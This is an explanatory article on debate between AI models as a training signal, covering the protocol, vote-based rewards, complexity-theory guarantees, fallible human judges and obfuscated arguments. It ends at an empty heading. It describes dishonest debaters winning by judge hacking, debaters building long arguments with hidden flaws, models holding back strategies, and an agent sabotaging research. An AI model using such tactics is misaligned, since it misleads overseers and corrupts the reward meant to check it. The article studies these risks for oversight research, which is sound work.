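# Debate between AI models as a training signal on questions without ground truth

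## How debate training works and what it means to lack ground truth

In debate training, two AI models, often copies of the same one, argue about the answer to a question before a judge, either a person or another model. The judge picks a winner, and the verdict becomes the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to do more of whatever earns a high score. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for a person to check alone.

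Most experiments with debate use questions that have a ground truth, meaning a correct answer that someone can establish independently of the judge's opinion. The experimenter can then count how often the judge votes for the wrong answer. Nobody can do that for contested questions, where informed people disagree and no accepted check settles the matter. Much of moral philosophy and a good part of politics consist of such questions. The judge's verdict can still serve as a reward on them, since the training algorithm only needs a number. It is much less clear whether a model trained on that number will learn to reason well or just to persuade.

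### The game, step by step

The players are two debaters, Alice and Bob, and a judge. One round of training runs as follows.

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may choose the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The verdict becomes a pair of rewards. Alice gets a number r between 0 and 1, and Bob gets 1 − r, so whatever one gains the other loses.
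6. The training algorithm adjusts the models so that answers and statements like the winning ones become more likely, and a new round begins.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, and a judge who stopped there would side with Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind. A debater who switches answers midway loses. If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali had already beaten her first answer.

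Those few statements stand in for a far larger body of argument that the judge never reads. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. A novice cannot tell whether an opening move is good, but after two strong players have finished the game the novice can count the score. For debate the comparison works only if a debater who says something false can expect the opponent to expose it, and to do so in terms the judge can follow. The paper's central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues treat its truth in any given setting as a matter for experiment. (Complexity theory gives a formal version, with ideal debaters and a judge who makes no errors.)

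The two debaters are usually copies of one model. This setup, called self-play, was also used to train AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go. Self-play keeps the debaters evenly matched, which matters because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. But if both copies learn to be honest, they might lose the skill of exposing lies for lack of practice, and one of them could then go back to lying and win for a while.

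Human verdicts are slow and expensive to collect, so under the 2018 proposal developers collect a limited number and train a model to predict them. That model then judges most of the debates. It can be weaker than the debaters if judging an argument is easier than making one. Developers can test the model judge by comparing its verdict with a person's on the same debate. This test measures agreement with people, so if the people are wrong, a model judge with a perfect score makes the same mistakes.

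### How votes become a reward

Suppose the question is whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient to spare him distress. Alice says yes and Bob says no. Ten judges read the debate and seven vote for Alice, so r is 0.7 and Bob's reward is 0.3. A common form of reinforcement learning compares each reward with a baseline, here 0.5, which is what either of two evenly matched debaters would expect. Alice finishes 0.2 above it and Bob 0.2 below. The update that follows from Alice's side of the debate is

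change in the model ∝ (r − 0.5) × ∇ log p(Alice's words),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the words Alice used, and ∇ log p is the direction of adjustment that makes those words more likely. Bob's side has the same form with −0.2 in front, so his words become less likely. Alice's words include her opening answer. After enough debates like this one, the model says yes more often when someone asks it about doctors and lies.

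Alice could have won her seven votes by finding a real inconsistency in Bob's position, by telling a moving story about a patient, or by citing a survey that does not exist and that Bob failed to challenge. In each case r is 0.7, and the update reinforces what she said equally strongly. The reward is calculated from the votes alone, with no separate term for whether Alice was right. The votes depend on what the judges read and what they already believed. Bob's objections are a check on Alice, but they affect the reward only by changing votes.

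A small experiment in the 2018 paper shows how much an answer key adds. It used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Two debaters saw the whole image, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. The judge, a simple image classifier, saw only the pixels that the debaters revealed, one at a time, up to six. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, while the honest debater won 88.9% of debates when the liar had to name a digit at the start. When the liar could change its answer along the way, the honest debater won only 74.4%.

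A lying debater could persuade the judge particularly easily that a 5 was an 8, or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues could see this weakness because every MNIST image comes with a label. Without labels, a false win for 8 would have looked like any other win. The debaters in this experiment searched for good pixels afresh in each game and did not learn from their wins, but a debater in training would have learned to claim 8 whenever it could. This would be judge hacking, which means winning reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by answering or arguing well.

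### Formats of debate

The digit experiment was an assigned-side debate, in which the experimenter tells each debater which answer to defend. In the basic game, the debaters choose their own answers, and nobody has to lie. Irving and colleagues assigned sides to test whether honesty is the better strategy. If the honest side beats every liar, it is, and a model free to choose should settle on it. But the test only works if someone knows which side is honest. A developer could also assign yes and no on the question of the dying patient, and might find that yes wins 70% of the time. That would show that yes is easier to argue before that judge, which could be because it is true or for many other reasons.

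In a proposer-critic debate, one model gives an answer and another assesses or attacks it. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a post published alongside the paper, introduces the whole method similarly, as asking an AI to point out the flaws in a proposed action. Because the critic does not have to defend a rival answer, the format suits essays and plans, which may have no natural opposite to argue for.

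In consultancy, one model argues to the judge without an opponent, either for an answer the experimenter assigned or, in open consultancy, for an answer it chooses. Researchers use it mainly as a comparison for debate. If judges do as well after hearing a single consultant as after a debate, the second debater hasn't helped them.

Experiments also differ in the advantage debaters have over the judge. In the digit game the advantage was an information gap, since the debaters could see evidence that the judge could not. Debate is ultimately meant for a capability gap, in which everyone sees the same material but the debaters reason better about it. In 2018 no model reasoned better than people on most tasks, so Irving and colleagues gave the debaters extra knowledge in place of extra ability. Extra knowledge is only a loose substitute in philosophy, where a judge can usually read everything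 the debaters can and still be unable to tell which argument is better.

### Training a model and helping a judge

A model trained through debate does not have to keep debating once training is over. Irving and colleagues note that the process can then stop after the second step, in which the model states its answer to the question it has received, so it needs no opponent or judge. The training debates now matter only through their effect on which answers the model gives.

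People can also use debate without training a model. A reviewer deciding whether a piece of research is sound could have two existing models argue about it and then make up her own mind. Studies of this use are called inference-only experiments, and they usually measure whether debate makes the judge more accurate. Their results are relevant to training, because a judge who is misled by debate will also give misleading rewards, but they can't settle whether training will work. Over thousands of training debates, a judge's random errors tend to cancel out, but the model can learn to exploit a consistent error, such as favoring a confident tone. A reviewer who reads one debate may make the same error, but only once, and the debaters haven't been trained against her.

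### Why anyone wants such a signal

Reinforcement learning needs something to reward, but much valuable intellectual work has no reliable measure of quality. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as a model's error in predicting text. In normal science, as he uses the term, researchers can check their work with experiments and mathematical proof. Conceptual research is work that people must evaluate without either. They reach a view by thinking and arguing, and never get to see the answer. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and certain kinds of political debate. Relativity is conceptually deep but does not count, because physicists could test its predictions and check the mathematics.

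Carlsmith is interested in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Parts of it are conceptual research by his definition, including identifying threats that have not yet appeared and building the overall argument that a system is safe. He lists the 2018 debate paper as an example. For AI systems to do such work as well as the best human experts, someone has to be able to tell good work from bad. Otherwise the model may learn to appeal to the evaluator's biases, or the evaluator may not know what to make of its output. Debate is one of several techniques he lists for using AI to help humans evaluate work.

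Carlsmith has doubts about how far debate can go. He suggests that a large team of untrained online workers would struggle to assess a new piece of string theory, even if they could listen to AIs debating it. His target is also more modest than truth, since the signal only has to be good enough to get expert-level work from a model capable of it. Philosophy offers some help here, because analytic philosophers agree reasonably well on what makes an objection forceful or an argument interesting, however much they disagree about conclusions. An *AI philosophy competition* that closed to entries on 31 October 2026 relies on this kind of agreement, with a committee that includes David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves choosing the winning essays. A developer who used such prizes as a reward would be training a model towards the committee's taste. That might be a good target, but Carlsmith thinks that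 even this much disagreement among experts is reason for pessimism.

Debate training assumes that judging an answer is easier than producing one. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike defends this as a general principle, pointing out that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can choose a phone they couldn't build. He allows for exceptions, and philosophy may be one. In a forum thread from Leike's time at OpenAI, *[Link] Why I’m optimistic about OpenAI’s alignment approach*, a commenter asked whether his plan to automate alignment research meant automating philosophy too. The reply, evidently from Leike himself, was that evaluation is often much harder in philosophy than in technical work, and that he was not sure it is always easier than generation. It is much easier to imagine an AI writing a charismatic manifesto that persuades readers and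 is very hard to refute than to imagine it doing the same with a claim about mathematics or data. He doubted that many philosophical problems need to be solved to prevent the worst outcomes. The commenter answered that even a few could be a big problem, and worried in particular that the automation might seem to work while people accepted persuasive arguments that were wrong.

The forum essay *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compares philosophy with the malformed hands that image generators used to draw. Anyone can spot a sixth finger, so developers got quick feedback on the problem, whereas good philosophy is hard to recognise. A commenter asked why human evaluation, including debate, would not be enough. On this view, philosophy is not special, because bad philosophy that looks good poses the same problem as bad economic policy that looks good, and the thing to work on is accurate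 reward in general. The objection is fair, but a bad economic policy, unlike bad philosophy, has effects that somebody may eventually observe.

### Three kinds of question

The phrase "no ground truth" covers at least three situations, and Carlsmith's examples of conceptual research happen to include one of each.

Some questions have answers that take a lot of work or time to find. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob defends the lemma, and they narrow the dispute to a single inference that the judge can check. A complete check would settle whether the proof has a mistake, but it would take far more work. Forecasts also belong in this group, because their answers become known only with time. For all these questions, researchers can in principle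 discover a judge's errors, and they can test debate on smaller problems of the same type whose answers they already know.

Other questions involve disputed evidence. One is whether quantitative easing, the purchase of bonds by central banks to stimulate an economy, helped growth and employment more than it hurt them. Economists have plenty of data but, as Carlsmith remarks, they often cannot run controlled experiments and have to fit their explanations to the data they already have. Informed people therefore draw different conclusions from the same figures. There is presumably a fact about what would have happened without the policy, but no one can observe it. A debate could still expose a misquoted figure or a study that the other side left out, but the judge has to decide how much weight to give the remaining studies.

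Other questions have no agreed method for answering them, and perhaps no correct answer. One example is whether a world of ten billion very happy people is better than a vastly larger one whose inhabitants have lives barely worth living. Two philosophers could agree on every empirical detail of both worlds and still disagree about which is better. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* raises the possibility that ethics is especially difficult to evaluate, even by the standards of conceptual research, and that it is specific to humans rather than objectively correct. If so, it is hard to define what would count as a mistake by the judge. It might be a verdict that the judge would take back after longer reflection, or one that most other people would reject, and a debater could do well by one of these standards and badly by the other.

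Questions of disputed evidence and questions with no agreed method are contested in the sense defined above. A question that would merely take too long to settle may not be contested, since people can agree on how they would settle it. Real controversies often mix these kinds of question. Whether to ban factory farming depends partly on how much hens and pigs suffer, on which the evidence is disputed, and partly on how much their suffering should count against cheaper food for people, which more research on the animals would not settle. Debaters arguing about a ban will move between these two questions, and the judge gives a single verdict on the whole debate.

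## What the mathematical proofs guarantee and what they assume about the judge

Much of the early case for debate rested on a theorem. In the 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program and showed that, with the help of two perfect debaters, it could correctly decide far more questions than it could alone. Later proofs use more realistic debaters and require less of the judge's time, but most still assume that the judge answers the last, smallest question in the debate correctly. On contested topics, people disagree about the answer to that last question.

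### One path through a tree of claims

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the question. A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of that length, such as the square. For a question 50 symbols long, the square is 2,500 steps, while trying every string of 50 zeros and ones takes about 10<sup>15</sup> steps. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play at Go with a limit on the number of moves.

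Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge before whom perfect debaters reach the right answer. Suppose Alice argues for yes and Bob for no, and let H be the judge's program. Alice is sure to win the debate about question q if

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = yes.

In words, Alice has an opening statement x₁ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₂), she has a further statement x₃, and so on until the judge says yes. Mathematicians already knew how to write every PSPACE problem in this form, and debate turns the formula into a game. With one statement and no opponent, the same kind of judge can only handle problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found.

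Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem by counting prime numbers. In a small version of their example, Alice claims there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six. She must say how many of the seven are in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong. They repeat this with the chosen half until one number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's split | True split | Bob disputes |
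|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 15 |

The judge checks that each split adds up, then tests whether 15 is prime. It is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. If a total is wrong but its two halves add up to it, at least one half must also be wrong, so Bob can always follow the error down to a single number. If Alice had said six and split her counts correctly, Bob would have had nothing to dispute. For the numbers below about a million, the debate takes 20 splits, and the judge still tests only one number.

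The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, however much computation this takes. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) also criticizes such guarantees for leaving out learning, since training may never find a winning honest strategy even if one exists.

### Cross-examination and a judge with little time

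In the basic game, a liar can adapt each answer to the ones before it. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues added cross-examination to debate, which makes this harder. One debater, Bob, can question a copy of the other, Alice, that has not seen her earlier answers. The copies have to agree with each other, so Alice must in effect fix all her answers in advance. With perfect debaters, cross-examination extends the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are too long for the judge to read in full.

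*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses the assumption of unrealistic computing power. In its protocols, an honest debater needs only polynomial time to win, even against a liar with unlimited time. In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob points to one step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the reasoning is. One of the paper's examples is a legal contract in which every passage matters but no expert has time to read the whole draft.

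A second version allows for judges who disagree. Suppose a researcher studying whether caffeine helps students learn plans to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice, one of the two debaters, drops a study and predicts that three quarters of people would call it flawed. If Bob, the other debater, objects, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three quarters. The honest side wins at least 60% of debates under this version, and repeating the debate can raise that rate.

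This version requires the final answer to be fairly insensitive to small shifts in the raters' opinions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number K, and the number of human judgements required grows with K². For a given K, the number of judgements is fixed, but with the constants printed in the protocol it is in the tens of millions even when K is 1, because the raters have to estimate a probability to within a fraction of a percentage point.

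### The human oracle

Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that anyone can query. Its inner workings play no part in the proof. The debaters can query it too, since a well-trained model can predict what people would say. In the contract example, a passage is correct if people judge it correct. The caffeine protocol likewise rewards Alice for predicting the raters accurately, and has no separate test of whether the study is flawed.

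The proofs establish that a short debate gives the same answer as a much longer process in which people judge every step. Concluding that this answer is true requires assuming that the longer process finds the truth. The assumption is easy to accept for primes, because a program can test whether 15 is prime without error. But a debate about the dying patient might end at the claim that sparing him distress matters more than his right to know. The judge can accept or reject that claim, but whether the judgment is correct is a smaller version of the original dispute.

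Later protocols still use the oracle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) includes it in a protocol that addresses arguments whose flaws neither debater can feasibly find. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), the judge consults it to settle a disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed the case of an oracle that is wrong on some questions as an open problem.

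### A safety case built on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what else a developer would have to show before relying on debate training. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

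1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best strategies in the game.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers only a small fraction of the time.
3. The error rate stays low in use, because debate training continues.
4. Errors at that rate are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

These claims rest on three main assumptions. The first is that debaters don't hold back strong strategies to stop training from reinforcing them. The second is that debaters can't win with flawed arguments that are infeasible to refute. The third is "good human input", meaning that the judges' verdicts, or a model's imitation of those verdicts, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach the judges.

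Human input matters most for the second claim. Buhl and colleagues imagine a process M that produces every possible argument and counterargument and consults a judge at the end of every branch. M is too large to run in practice. A proof can show that debate gives nearly the same output as M, but the developer also has to show that M's output is mostly true. One danger is that a debater uses the same word in different senses on different branches. In a moral debate, "harm" might mean pain on one branch and a violated right on another. A judge who sees only the ends of the branches could approve each step of an invalid argument. Cross-examination can catch this, but the protocol Buhl and colleagues had in mind does not include it.

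The forum version of the sketch, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes how a developer might test the judges for systematic errors. In mathematics the developer can compare verdicts with known answers, though accuracy there may not carry over to other subjects. Where there are no known answers, the developer can check whether the verdicts look roughly reasonable and whether the judges show known biases, but would miss any bias nobody has thought of.

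Buhl and colleagues limit their case to technical questions about AI research that don't involve value judgements, partly because they expect people to be less systematically biased about them. They do not think anyone can make a strong safety argument yet, even for these questions. A developer who wanted to train on moral questions would need a different argument that the judges are reliable.

### Judges who are wrong some of the time

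Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposed the weaker assumption that judges may be systematically wrong on up to a fraction ε of questions, without anyone needing to know which ones. To compensate, Bob may overrule the judge on any set of questions that makes up at most ε of the total. With ideal debaters, Alice then wins exactly when she has an argument that survives that many errors.

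Suppose the judge could face 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may overrule ten answers. Alice has three arguments for her conclusion, each sufficient on its own, and no two depend on the same question. Bob can win by overruling one answer in each. If Alice had twelve such arguments, he could defeat at most ten, and she would win. Her win would be good evidence for her conclusion, because the judge's own mistakes, also ten at most, could not have affected all twelve arguments.

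The drawback is that Alice loses whenever her case rests on a few points, even if the judge is right about all of them. This gets worse as the pool of questions grows. If there are a million questions and 500 concern the ethics of dying, Bob may overrule 10,000, enough to cover the whole subject. He could then defeat the claim that a doctor may lie and, in another debate, the claim that a doctor may not. Wei Dai, a writer on AI and philosophy, raised this difficulty in the comments, using the example of whether a computer program ever halts. The protocol would be safe on such questions only because it would never endorse an answer.

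It also matters which questions ε refers to. Judges who are wrong on 1% of everyday questions could be wrong on most of the strange ones that trained debaters steer them towards. A developer can measure ε on the questions that come up in trained debates, since the transcripts record them, but a low error rate on those questions would still be an assumption.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, rely on a similar condition in a method with one model and no opponent. If changing a small fraction of the human answers would not change the result, the judge only needs to make spot checks. They consider this a natural requirement, since people make mistakes anyway, and suggest meeting it by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote. Voting can correct one person's mistake but not one that most people share, and UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* research agenda warns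 that judges' biases are highly correlated.

Wei Dai's other objection was that nobody can measure ε when there are no correct answers to compare with the judges' answers. Irving replied that developers could sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on teams of experts with plenty of time, and use these to estimate ε. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task and then lower it a little, though he admitted that this option "isn't amazing".

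Neither reply solves the problem for contested questions. A panel of philosophers who spend a month on the dying patient may well disagree with a rater who spends ten minutes, but their disagreement measures the rater's error rate only if the panel is right. The second option sets ε by how cautious the developer can be, which is unrelated to how often the judges are wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also allows for human mistakes, but its guarantees depend on error rates that each user has to supply.

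### A judge who trusts the debaters

The proofs also require the judge to vote by a particular rule, which may not be the one a judge would naturally use. Suppose training has worked and Alice, who answers first, is nearly always right. A judge who votes for the answer most likely to be true will get used to voting for Alice. When Bob catches her in a false statement, the judge may reasonably decide that she made a slip and her answer is still probably correct. Alice then loses nothing by lying, so she no longer has the incentive that made her honest.

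This objection fails for the prime-counting game. Once the judge finds that 15 is not prime, Alice's total cannot be right, whatever her record. The same is true whenever the disputed step decides the answer. In the debate about the doctor, however, Bob may show that Alice misquoted a survey while leaving it open whether the doctor may lie. A judge who votes on the overall question may still choose Alice, and her misquotation then goes unpunished. If the judge votes only on the disputed statement, Bob wins and accuracy is rewarded, but the result is little evidence of whether the doctor may lie. The proofs avoid choosing between these two ways of voting by assuming that the final step settles the whole question, which is true of few moral arguments.

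### What the theorems cover

The theorems fit best with questions whose answers exist but take a lot of work to find, such as whether a very long proof contains a mistake. They fit forecasts less well, because the fact that would settle the debate lies in the future. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin flip, which two debaters cannot usefully argue about if nobody ever reveals the coin.

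When the evidence is disputed, debate can make sure that a model follows a research plan as human raters would, as in the caffeine example. But two economists studying quantitative easing might choose plans with different rules for which studies to admit, and the plans could give opposite results even if debate made sure that both were followed faithfully. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let Alice propose and justify the plan herself, but then the raters have to decide whether the plan is sound.

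Weighing evidence is another difficulty. Irving and colleagues note that debate handles several considerations perfectly if they combine by a simple operation such as addition, but that it is unclear whether it does so in general. Ten studies that use the same data are weaker evidence than ten independent ones, and *automated alignment is harder than you think* identifies such correlated evidence as a problem that debate has no good way to handle yet.

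Without an agreed method, there is no defined correct answer for the theorems to guarantee. The UK AISI agenda acknowledges that for problems without a perfect answer, current theorems give no guarantees and debate "could output anything". It proposes proving a weaker property, that debate returns the model's honest best guess, but leaves the definition of honesty open.

A developer could define the right answer as whatever a chosen panel would conclude after judging every branch of the argument. If the panel's answers were stable enough, the theorems would apply. But a panel that ranks worlds by total well-being could prefer a vast population with lives barely worth living, while a panel that ranks them by average well-being would prefer ten billion very happy people. Debate could correctly reproduce either panel's conclusion, and models trained to match the different panels would then give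 opposite answers.

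## Arguments whose flaws nobody can find

In the prime-counting game, Bob wins because he can always tell which half of the range has the wrong count. Debate depends on this ability to locate errors even when the question has a correct answer and the judge makes no mistakes. If Alice's argument contains an error that Bob cannot locate, he can only say that something in it must be wrong, and Alice could say the same about a sound argument from Bob.

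### The physics debates

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe running into this problem in 2020, in experiments where people played the debaters and the questions came from physics. Barnes explained on Filan's podcast, AXRP, that the debaters knew the subject well and the judges were crowd workers who did not, which imitated the gap between a capable model and its human supervisors. Many of the first judges were careless, so the researchers then accepted only people who passed a short critical reasoning test and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

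At first, dishonest debaters did well by dodging questions and by changing what their words meant halfway through. Barnes and Christiano made this harder by requiring explicit lists of claims and adding cross-examination. But a dishonest debater could still build a long argument out of plausible steps, with a fatal error somewhere inside. The researchers constructed such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, including ones about an iceberg and a ball on a string. The only obvious way to find the error was to check every step.

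An obfuscated argument is a flawed argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate. The cases that worried Barnes and Christiano have four features:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong.
- A few false steps are enough to make the argument fail.
- There are too many steps to find the false ones by checking at random.
- A debater with a sound argument of similar length cannot convince the judge that an opponent would have found a flaw if there were one.

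Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes that nobody has found. The question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself. Bob correctly says yes. He cites a fast test that shows a number is composite without finding its factors, and he proves in two steps that the test is reliable. Alice says no. She picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could factor the number. Alice replies that one of the two steps in his proof must be false too, although she can't tell which. If the debate continues into narrower and narrower ranges, it will almost certainly end at a range that contains no factor.

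Barnes and Christiano do not expect this particular trick to fool a judge for long. Bob could explain that mathematicians are good at finding mistakes in short proofs and bad at factoring huge numbers, so a failed search is much stronger evidence in his case than in hers. Barnes and Christiano found no such difference in the physics debates.

They also describe how to make these arguments. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would support her answer and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. If her answer is F and the subclaim is A, she asserts "A" and "if A, then F". Since F is false, exactly one of these is false, and she doesn't know which. She can split each of them again in the same way, which gives four claims, one of them false. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, and still only one is false.

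### One false step in a hundred

Suppose Alice defends a wrong answer with a 100-step argument. One step is false, neither debater knows which, and Bob may challenge one step before a judge who never errs. He can only guess, so he finds the error 1 time in 100 and Alice wins the other 99. Because Bob usually loses despite defending the correct answer, training on these verdicts would teach the model to stop saying that an argument contains a mistake it cannot find, even when that is the most accurate thing it can say. Letting Bob challenge 50 steps would give him an even chance, but the judge would then have to check half the argument, and debate is supposed to reduce the judge's work.

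The judge could instead side with Bob whenever he makes this complaint about a long argument. But now suppose that Alice is right and all 100 of her steps are true. Bob says that each has a 1% chance of being false. This sounds like a modest doubt, but if the doubts are independent, the probability that every step holds is

0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37,

so Alice's conclusion is probably false if Bob's estimates are right. She says that each step is certain and he says 99%. To decide between them from a single step, the judge would have to tell those two levels of confidence apart. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the largest disagreement over any final claim was about 100% against 96%, and they thought it unreasonable to expect such precision from a judge. A rule that long arguments lose would therefore punish Alice's sound argument along with the flawed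 one. A model trained under it would learn to avoid long arguments altogether, including the ones that people most need help in checking.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if random checks would find its flaws. The argument must be either short enough to search or robust enough that only a large number of errors could overturn it. They doubted that the arguments for many important decisions meet this condition. Years of experience can justify an expert's 90% confidence even if the expert can't write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

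A 2024 forum post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, explores one possible remedy, in which Bob tests whether Alice could know what she asserts. In the factoring example, he multiplies two primes he chose, so he knows the product's factors, and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether it has a factor in some range. If the copy doesn't know, Alice probably could not have known the answers to her own subclaims either. The test works only if Bob can build problems that look just like the real ones, and the post also describes mathematical problems for which he cannot. In ethics, he would need a dilemma that was as hard as the one under debate but whose correct answer he already knew.

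### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a different solution in 2025, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Bob only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, and no longer has to find the flaw.

1. Alice, the prover, states an answer. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
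3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. If these imply a different probability for the current claim from the one Bob gave before, Alice gains if she predicted the direction of the change and loses if she predicted the opposite.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and they repeat the process.
6. In the last round, the judge decides whether the current claim is true, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from that verdict.

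Alice also gets a small payment at the start, which is larger on average when Bob thinks her answer is more likely. Bob loses whatever she gains, and the stakes rise each round.

Return to the flawed argument of 100 steps, and put all of them in a single round. Bob says that the conclusion is false because exactly one step is false, and that each step is equally likely to be the false one. Each therefore has a 99% chance of being true. His probabilities are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from step 4. She then picks a step and says that 99% is too low. If the step is true she gains 0.01, and if it is false she loses 0.99. On average she gets

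0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

Under the old rules she won 99 debates in 100 with the same argument.

Bob can abuse this, though. If all 100 steps are true and he gives the same probabilities anyway, Alice gains only 0.01 in the last round. He has denied a true conclusion at almost no cost. The protocol can't reward Alice properly for an argument that so small an error would overturn, and this is why the theorem has a stability condition. Suppose each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if

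probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε.

Changing one randomly chosen step in the chain of 100 always overturns the conclusion, but each step has only a 1/100 chance of being the one changed, so ρ is 100. ρ is only 4 for the claim that most studies find a drug effective when 60 out of 90 do. To remove the majority, 15 of the 60 would have to be wrong, and if those 15 are chosen at random, each favorable study has a 1/4 chance of being changed.

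*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that if Alice can answer all her subclaims correctly and her argument is stable, she earns a certain minimum reward by being honest, whatever Bob does. It also proves that if she is often wrong, whether or not her argument is stable, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward below this minimum and uses not much more computation than she does. Together, these results imply that if Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as he can, Alice does best by answering nearly all questions correctly. Like the earlier proofs, these assume that the judge's final answer is right.

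Stability also determines how many debates training requires. With three rounds and ten subclaims per round, random challenges would find a single hidden error once in 1,000 debates. If ρ is 4, the reward becomes informative after on the order of 4³ = 64 debates.

The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs his probabilities needs the correct answers to the subclaims, so nobody can run it in practice. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar strategy. The first version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error.

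*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol. Bob can win immediately by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he challenges a subclaim at random, with odds weighted towards those that matter most to the conclusion. The guarantee covers each individual question, whereas the earlier one held only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that if an argument has d levels, each with sensitivity ρ, any protocol that relies only on people's verdicts needs on the order of ρ<sup>d</sup> of them to detect a flaw reliably. Cutting the chain of 100 steps into smaller pieces doesn't help. Repeatedly halving it lowers ρ to 2 at each level, but reaching single steps takes seven levels, so the number of verdicts needed is still on the order of 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128.

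### Whether this solves the problem

When Brown-Cohen and Irving presented the protocol from *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) on a forum, Barnes praised the mathematics but wrote that it should not much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. She argued that a protocol could always stop such arguments from winning by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She saw the hard part as accepting the sound arguments that look the same, and she did not think the new protocol could do that for her original examples. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading.

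Irving agreed, adding that most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem and that he hoped to see more debates with human participants. Jacob Pfau, who worked on the safety case described earlier, was less persuaded. He suspected that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments should change their minds, because they had not realised that such arguments threaten only a protocol's ability to accept sound arguments.

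The result is progress for developers who mainly want to avoid rewarding false answers, but those who want a model to learn long and delicate arguments are no further along than Barnes and Christiano were in 2020. Barnes acknowledged that her honest debaters may have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving report that a stable argument always exists when there is enough independent evidence, but they leave open how often there is enough and whether a judge could tell that it is independent.

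### An attempt to train it

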